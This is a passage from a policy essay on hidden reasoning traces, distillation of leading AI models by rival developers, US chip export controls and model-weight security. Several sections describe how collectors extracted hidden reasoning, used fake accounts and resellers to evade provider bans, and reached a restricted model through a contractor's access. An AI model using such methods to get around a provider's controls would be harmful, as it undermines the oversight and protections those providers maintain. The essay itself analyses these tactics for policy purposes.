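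The estimate also assumes that a suitable base model was ready. OpenAI's traces, if collected in September 2024, could not have produced R1 much sooner, because R1's base model came out only in late December. But they could have improved other models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, available since that September, later reached about o1-mini's level after training on R1's traces. Training on OpenAI's traces might therefore have produced a fairly strong open model before R1, even if R1 had still come out when it did.

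DeepSeek might not have used the traces at all. R1-Zero acquired its mathematical ability without any, and a laboratory can choose whichever route is faster. If R is the time it needs to rediscover the method and C is the time it needs to copy, then

delay from hiding = R − C if copying is faster, and 0 if it isn't.

At a given level of model ability, hiding traces could delay other developers only until Alibaba or DeepSeek published traces from a similar model.

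If OpenAI had been unable to hide the traces, it might have delayed o1 or sold it only to selected customers. Competitors would then have lacked both the model's answers and a public demonstration that the method worked, and the lag might have been longer than it was.

GPT-4 had no separate reasoning trace to hide, so customers could read everything it wrote, yet an open model took about 16 months to match it. R1 approached o1 much faster, even though o1's most useful text was hidden. The cases differ in many ways, chiefly that matching GPT-4 required a much larger base model than open developers had, while matching o1 mainly required new training on top of an existing one. This rough comparison suggests that the size of the model a developer had to build mattered more than whether it could read all of the rival model's text.

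### Other causes of the lag

Followers would lag even if every trace were public, and the main reason is probably that they have less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and must train smaller models. Epoch notes that even if such a company learned a rival's method on the day of release, it would need a new training run, which might take three months. That would account for most of a four-month lag. Training time mattered less for the first reasoning models, since R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only about eight days.

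The leaders may also have an advantage in talent. According to the same article, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes Z.ai's closeness to the frontier mainly to the company's skill, noting that its first GLM model dates from March 2021.

The published lags are based on release dates, so they understate how far ahead the leaders were when measured from the end of training. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Anthropic took up to 114 days to get from a trained Mythos to the public release of Claude Fable 5. This extra lead has nothing to do with hidden traces, because outsiders cannot query an unreleased model.

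Other factors, such as open publication, shorten the lag and may conceal an effect of hiding. DeepSeek's published recipe let many groups skip the search for a method. Epoch gives an older example from biology, in which a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Publication also helps leaders, who read followers' papers.

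Labs that were catching up also trained on the leading models' answers, and if Anthropic's accusations are correct, some collected hidden reasoning as well. The observed lag therefore comes from a period when the hiding was imperfect. A provider that kept its traces completely secret might gain more time than OpenAI did with o1, but we can't tell from the historical record how much more.

Benchmark tuning has a similar effect on the figures. If open models are really eight to ten months behind, there is more delay to explain, and hidden traces could account for more of it. But weaker performance on unfamiliar problems could equally come from smaller models, less varied training data or fewer business customers to learn from.

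### Estimates of distillation's share

An estimate of how much distillation of every kind has helped followers would set an upper limit on the value of the traces. In April 2026, Epoch AI made what it called a weak guess that distillation might let a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. On that guess, distillation would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing but not remove it.

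The evidence behind that guess varies widely by subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the distilled models reached a given score on GPQA Diamond with several times less pretraining computation than ordinary models needed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Epoch describes the reduction as multiple orders of magnitude, which on a generous reading means a factor of hundreds or more. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats this as an upper limit on distillation's effect. Epoch also doubts that distillation alone is enough for reasoning, because a model that must work in many different settings usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

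The following month, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said there was no careful quantitative work on how much of followers' progress came from distillation. Later attempts have not filled the gap. In July, scaling01 looked for a moment when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally, and found that Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but it could also be that catching up is easier than leading, that the companies trained for public tests, or that they were lucky. The writer did not consider it a particularly good estimate. SCSP, which is much more alarmed about distillation, concluded in October that it is impossible to tell from benchmark scores alone which Chinese gains came from engineering and which from distillation.

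Even a precise figure for how much distillation helped followers would overstate the effect of hiding traces, because it would include what they learned from answers, summaries and the traces of open models. OpenAI came closer to the right comparison when it trained one student model on full traces and another on summaries. If it kept training the weaker student until it matched the stronger one, the extra time and computing would measure what the traces had saved.

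## Secrecy compared with controls on chips and model weights

Hiding reasoning traces is one way to slow the spread of advanced AI. Governments can also restrict the sale of chips, and developers can guard their models' weights against theft. Competitors can rediscover a secret method, and a leaked one can't be made secret again. Chip controls last longer because a developer needs chips for every training run and to serve every customer, although smuggling, rented hardware and Chinese-made chips weaken them. Weight security prevents the worst single loss, the theft of a whole model, but it is irrelevant when the developer publishes the weights. A company short of chips gains more from distillation, but only if it can query the model it wants to copy.

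### Secret methods

The wider case for secrecy covers training methods as well as traces. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, three months before the release of o1. He argued that American laboratories were developing techniques, including reinforcement learning, that would end AI's dependence on ever more internet text, but were guarding them no better than an ordinary start-up would. He thought a rival state that obtained these techniques would gain as much as if it had acquired far more chips.

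*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer using last year's methods would need almost three times as many chips to keep up. A stolen method is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a developer that has them can apply it to every later model it trains.

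Methods are hard to protect because many are so short. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and now leads a policy centre at Georgetown University, said that methods are often a few sentences long, perhaps only one, and that researchers who change jobs often carry them to other companies in their heads. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology.

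Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, listed 44 ways a method could leak, and described five levels of protection. The lowest two are ordinary good practice. Protecting against the most capable states would take far more, including buildings cut off from outside networks, government-style vetting, travel restrictions and on-site housing. Researchers with access to one top secret could not work on another, although much AI research combines ideas from different projects. The experts largely agreed that such measures would be expensive but disagreed about whether they were worth it.

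The main reply to Aschenbrenner is that a launch shows rivals what to pursue. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves give the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. o1 was a fairly direct test because it relied on the kind of technique Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. OpenAI kept its method private, yet DeepSeek released a comparable model within months of the launch, whereas the earlier rumours about Q* had not set off a visible race.

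Secrecy about a method therefore seems most useful before anyone sells a product based on it. It can last longer for details customers never see, such as how a developer filters its practice problems. The DAPO researchers had to work out several such details themselves, even though DeepSeek had published its recipe.

A secret also loses value even if nothing leaks. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, models how a capability spreads after someone has demonstrated it. Copying it usually gets cheaper over time as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and know-how spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring.

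### The costs and safety benefits of hiding traces

Hiding traces is cheap for the provider, which only has to change what its interface returns. Most of the cost falls on other people.

Hiding reasoning traces deprives paying customers of a way to check the model's work. When o3 was OpenAI's leading model, Asimov's Addendum noted that people were already using language models to assist lawyers, advise doctors and write software with little supervision. A summary is a weak substitute for the trace in such work because nobody outside the company can test how faithful the summary is.

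Hiding reasoning traces deprives outside safety researchers of evidence. They need many traces from a model to find out whether its written reasoning predicts its bad behaviour. They can get traces from open-weight models such as R1, but what they learn may not hold for Claude or GPT, which were trained differently and are more capable.

The main safety argument for hiding traces builds on OpenAI's reason for leaving o1's traces untrained. Hiding them avoids public pressure on the developer to train the model to write cleaner ones. If anyone could read every trace, customers and journalists would find offensive or alarming passages in some of them.

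Anthropic showed untrained traces to the public for about three months in 2025, so a provider can resist the pressure, though three months is a short test. The argument also depends on trusting the provider, because outsiders can't check whether it has kept its promise not to train hidden traces or how carefully it reads them. Hiding protects the evidence only if the provider leaves the traces untrained and reads them carefully.

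Letting a few outsiders see the traces would meet part of this objection. Toner distinguishes information that would mostly help competitors, such as training recipes and datasets, from information in which the public has a strong interest, such as safety test results, and finds little overlap between them. Reasoning traces are an exception because the same text is both training material and safety evidence. For sensitive information in general, Toner suggests disclosure to independent auditors, who could work in the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement. Auditors could read thousands of traces this way without giving competitors a usable dataset. Asimov's Addendum would go further and give full traces to businesses that use AI in critical applications, but each additional recipient could leak them.

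Hiding reasoning traces may have another safety benefit if it slows copying. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. In OpenAI's experiment, for example, traces of defensive security work improved a student model's ability to exploit software flaws. But the benefit can last no longer than the delay, which for the first reasoning models was probably two months at most.

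### Why a known method still needs chips

The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chips are physical, so two companies can't use the same one at once, as they could a method. A company that buys 10,000 chips this year will also need more next year.

R1-Zero shows how much work remains once a method is public. DeepSeek's recipe has 10,400 steps, with 32 problems in each and 16 attempts at every problem, which makes

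10,400 × 32 × 16 ≈ 5.3 million attempts.

If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the model generated about 53 billion tokens during training. Another developer that follows the same recipe has to generate a similar number, however well it understands the method.

DeepSeek did this reinforcement learning in about eight days on 512 chips, a small job for a large company. Cunningham also describes reinforcement learning as needing less computing power than pretraining in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But the computing power needed rises with the length of the task. At 500,000 tokens per attempt, close to the most OpenAI allowed in its security tests, 5.3 million attempts would use about 2.7 trillion tokens. Chip controls should therefore matter more for the long programming tasks of 2026 than they did for the mathematics problems of 2024.

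Serving customers can take even more computing power. If a million people each asked a reasoning model ten questions a day, and it generated 10,000 tokens per question, it would generate 100 billion tokens a day. That is almost twice as many as in R1-Zero's whole training run, under the assumption above.

Chinese developers have run short of computing power. In April 2026, Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* described outages, rationing and price rises at MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, had increased token use by tens or hundreds of times. All three companies already knew how to build reasoning models but could not run enough copies of them, a problem that no published method could solve.

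OpenAI's Greg Brockman similarly told reporters in July, when discussing cheap Chinese competition, that open models are not "magically cheap" because "everything is running on the same hardware", according to Semafor. OpenAI regards its chips and data centres as its main protection against competitors.

### How far the chip controls bite

Estimates of China's computing power vary mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. That figure includes Huawei's chips but not smuggled ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that China would own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026. King added that renting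 even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's supply by more than 60%.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute, including rented and smuggled hardware, at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The world total is about 20 million.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's computing power |
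|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% of the world total |
| King | Chips that China owns | Under 5% of the American total |
| King, with renting | The same, plus 60% | Up to about 8% of the American total |
| ChinaTalk | Owned, rented and smuggled chips | About 14% of the world total (9–24%) |

Even on the highest figure, all of China's developers together have access to less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

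People in the Chinese industry describe the shortage as serious. At a gathering of Chinese developers, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the country's prospects in frontier AI at "below 20 percent" and called even that very optimistic, according to Egypt Independent. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after the United States tightened its rules in November 2026. The rationing in April is stronger evidence than these statements because the companies lost business through it. But rising demand also contributed to the rationing, so the controls don't fully explain it.

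There are several ways around the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that their data shows restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about a million chips if each uses 1.4 kilowatts, roughly what an H100 needs including its share of servers and cooling. Smuggling would then account for over a third of ChinaTalk's central estimate, although ChinaTalk attributes most of the supply to domestic companies and rented hardware. At least one of the two accounts is probably fairly inaccurate.

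Renting chips was legal for years because the controls covered their sale but not their use from abroad. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off the customers the rule covers. Chinese developers may respond by training at home and serving customers from overseas.

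American rules can do less about Chinese-made chips than about any other gap in the chip controls. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that some of the training ran on them. Cunningham points out that "some of the training" could mean the first stage, which needs the most computing power, or only the lighter work afterwards, and Huawei did not specify which. If DeepSeek used Huawei's chips only for the lighter work, it still depended on American chips for the first stage.

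The controls also cost American companies sales. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said that the restrictions hurt in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips. Sytsma similarly concludes that export controls and cloud rules in general can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences, especially controls on the other things a person would need to cause harm with an AI model.

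### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it immediately, without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, which makes them hard but not impossible to smuggle out. A thief could also remove the safeguards and build on the model. Hiding traces doesn't protect against this kind of theft, because the thief can run the model and read the traces directly.

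A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the standard way of describing protection against such thefts. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says the report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack. The report matches five security levels to increasingly capable attackers.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
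| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first detailed standard for the highest security level. No leading developer appears to be near it. Lisa Thiergart estimated in a talk called *Security* that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts them at roughly SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates, because the companies don't publish their levels. If the estimates are right, the companies can stop criminals but probably not a determined intelligence service.

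Companies' plans for protecting model weights have also been modest. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it aimed to protect its weights from states, and concluded that Anthropic was not on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned to reach at most SL4, and only for AI that could do research with almost no human involvement. Companies may have revised these plans since.

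Spies and criminals have already stolen valuable material from the AI industry. Besides the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, Toner lists a Google employee who took confidential documents, many of them about the company's AI chips, and hackers who took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data. None of these thefts involved the weights of a leading model.

Weight security can hold for years and then fail in a day. Nobody can retrieve a stolen copy, but it becomes less valuable as the owner releases better models. A follower six months behind would catch up instantly, then begin to fall behind again unless it could use the stolen model to speed up its own research or steal the next one.

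Strong protection is also hard to achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* argues that reaching SL5 without losing productivity would take unprecedented coordination among AI companies, cloud providers, data-centre operators and governments. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect weights to be easier to secure than methods. Even at SL2, a rule that keeps weights on servers and off laptops removes whole categories of attack.

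None of this helps with open-weight models, whose developers can't take back the weights they have released. Open releases also limit what closed developers can protect. If a company distils a closed model and publishes the result, everyone gets whatever abilities it copied, even though the original weights never left their owner's servers.

### The barriers side by side

| | Hidden traces | Secret methods | Chip controls | Weight security |
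|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the barrier denies | The best text for training a copy | The knowledge of how to train such a model | The means to train and serve models | The finished model |
| How it fails | Extraction, reconstruction from summaries, or another developer's open traces | Leaks, departing staff, independent rediscovery | Smuggling, renting abroad, domestic chips | Theft, or the developer's own decision to publish |
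| How long it holds | Probably two months at most for the first reasoning models, and an unknown time for longer tasks | Mainly until launch, and longer for details that customers never see | As long as followers can't buy, rent or make enough chips | Until the first successful theft |
| What it costs | Less transparency for customers and less evidence for outside researchers | Restrictions on researchers that become severe at the highest levels | Lost sales, and a stronger incentive for China to make its own chips | Heavy spending on security, and slower work at the highest levels |

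### How the barriers affect one another

Distillation shifts computing work from the student's developer to the teacher's. When a collector asks Claude to solve a programming problem, the search for a solution runs on Anthropic's chips, and the collector needs its own chips only to train on the result. R1-Zero learned to reason through about 5.3 million attempts, whereas s1, a much weaker model, learned from 1,000 finished traces. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore treats distillation as one of three ways Chinese developers make up for their shortage of chips, along with industrial espionage and obtaining more computing power through smuggling, renting or domestic production.

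Hiding traces can thus make chip controls more effective. If a developer with few chips can't obtain good traces, it has to use those chips for reinforcement learning. This would be only a minor inconvenience for a developer with plenty of chips. The effect should be greatest for long tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of computing power and full traces seem to be more useful than summaries.

Chip controls limit what distillation can achieve. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how much computing power is available to train it. The developer also needs chips to serve the finished model, so a company that already rations its service can't sell a better model to many more people. Even someone who steals a model needs chips to run it for more than a few users.

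Developers can also limit distillation through restricted release, offering a model only to selected customers. This withholds answers and summaries, as well as traces, from everyone else. The best available evidence that it works is Anthropic's experience with its Mythos models. The company found no distillation attempts against them, while it attributed more than 150 million exchanges with its publicly available models to a single Chinese company. This isn't proof, because attempts may have gone undetected, but a campaign that relies on thousands of fake accounts would be hard to start when each customer needs individual approval.

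Restricted releases can also leak. Attack Surface AI describes reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day of its limited launch in April 2026, using access that Anthropic had given a contractor. A more basic weakness is that companies want to sell their models. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. If the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Fable, withholding Mythos protected much less than it seemed to.

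Governments can impose restrictions of this kind too. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it and to Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The order arose from a dispute over a possible way around the model's safeguards, not from distillation, but it shows how much harm such a measure can do. RUSI argues that customers abroad who can lose a model overnight have good reason to turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones. A restriction meant to slow the spread of American capabilities could therefore increase the influence of Chinese developers.

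By late November 2026, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese developers' use of rented chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their limits on using outputs for training, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes both as attacks on methods the companies had long relied on. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

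### The policy debate of 2026

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026 called NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He acknowledged that the copies do not fully match the originals but said they cost far less to develop, according to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026). The memo commits the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold those entities accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

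The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require regular assessments of distillation campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

In June CNAS published a longer list of proposals. It starts from the premise that nobody sees a whole campaign, because a collector can reach the same model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and each company sees only its own share of the requests. Amazon also promises its cloud customers that it won't pass their prompts to the models' developers, so Anthropic may know little about what people do with Claude there. Resellers make campaigns even harder to see, and one lists the cost of bans among its normal business expenses.

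CNAS wants companies to convert suspicious prompts into hashes, short codes calculated from the text, and put them in a shared database. Two companies with matching or similar hashes would know they were probably facing the same campaign, without showing each other what any customer wrote. Technology companies already use such a system to remove terrorist content.

The Frontier Model Forum has begun to host exchanges of this kind. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its publication *The AI Security Landscape*. CNAS argues that the Forum should also admit xAI, and that its work on distillation should include American services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many models. Toner adds that companies' lawyers advise them to share less than they could, for fear of breaking antitrust law, so both Toner and CNAS ask the Justice Department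 for guidance that would reassure them.

CNAS also proposes punishing those involved, with export restrictions on the resellers and an emergency order that would let the president bar American companies from serving named Chinese developers. Full financial sanctions would follow if the distillation continued. CNAS also supports the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department clear authority over access to chips and models through the cloud. The department has since regulated rented chips through its November rule, without waiting for Congress.

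In testimony, Toner agrees that Chinese companies distil American models but doubts that this is the main reason for their progress. Distillation can speed up or replace parts of training, but companies can't use it to steal a whole model. Toner therefore warns against measures aimed at distillation alone, which might make American products harder to use or take staff away from detecting cyberattacks. Toner instead recommends better cybersecurity at AI companies, clearer legal permission to vet and monitor employees with access to secrets, and intelligence work to find out how distillation campaigns are organised.

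Others object to calling distillation theft. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that copyright, patents and trade-secret law all fit distillation badly, because the collector receives only the kind of output any customer could get. Breaking a provider's terms is not usually a crime, but using false identities to get around a ban might be, so Sokhansanj would concentrate on fraudulent access.

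Trade-secret law protects only what a company makes a reasonable effort to keep secret, and Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if collectors obtained full hidden reasoning. In July Sokhansanj saw no evidence that they had, but in September Anthropic accused several companies of doing so. Hiding traces may therefore strengthen a provider's position in court even where it fails to stop the copying.

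How urgently to act depends mostly on how much distillation helps, which nobody has measured well. CNAS argues that policymakers can't wait for complete information, and that competitive companies would not spend so much on campaigns that weren't worthwhile. Sokhansanj wants a government institute to study the question before Congress adopts stronger measures. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, supports legislation but doubts that sanctions would deter state-backed developers, who might treat them as a cost of doing business, and warns that a badly drafted law could criminalise ordinary academic testing.

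Brockman told reporters in July that the public had good reason to care about distillation, but that "ultimately, there is a technical question". OpenAI looks for customers who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of training data. It later succeeded against extraction in its own tests, which supports Brockman's view on hidden traces. Better engineering helps less against a collector who wants only ordinary answers, spreads requests over several cloud providers and buys new accounts as fast as the old ones close. OpenAI needs information from other companies to counter this kind of collection.
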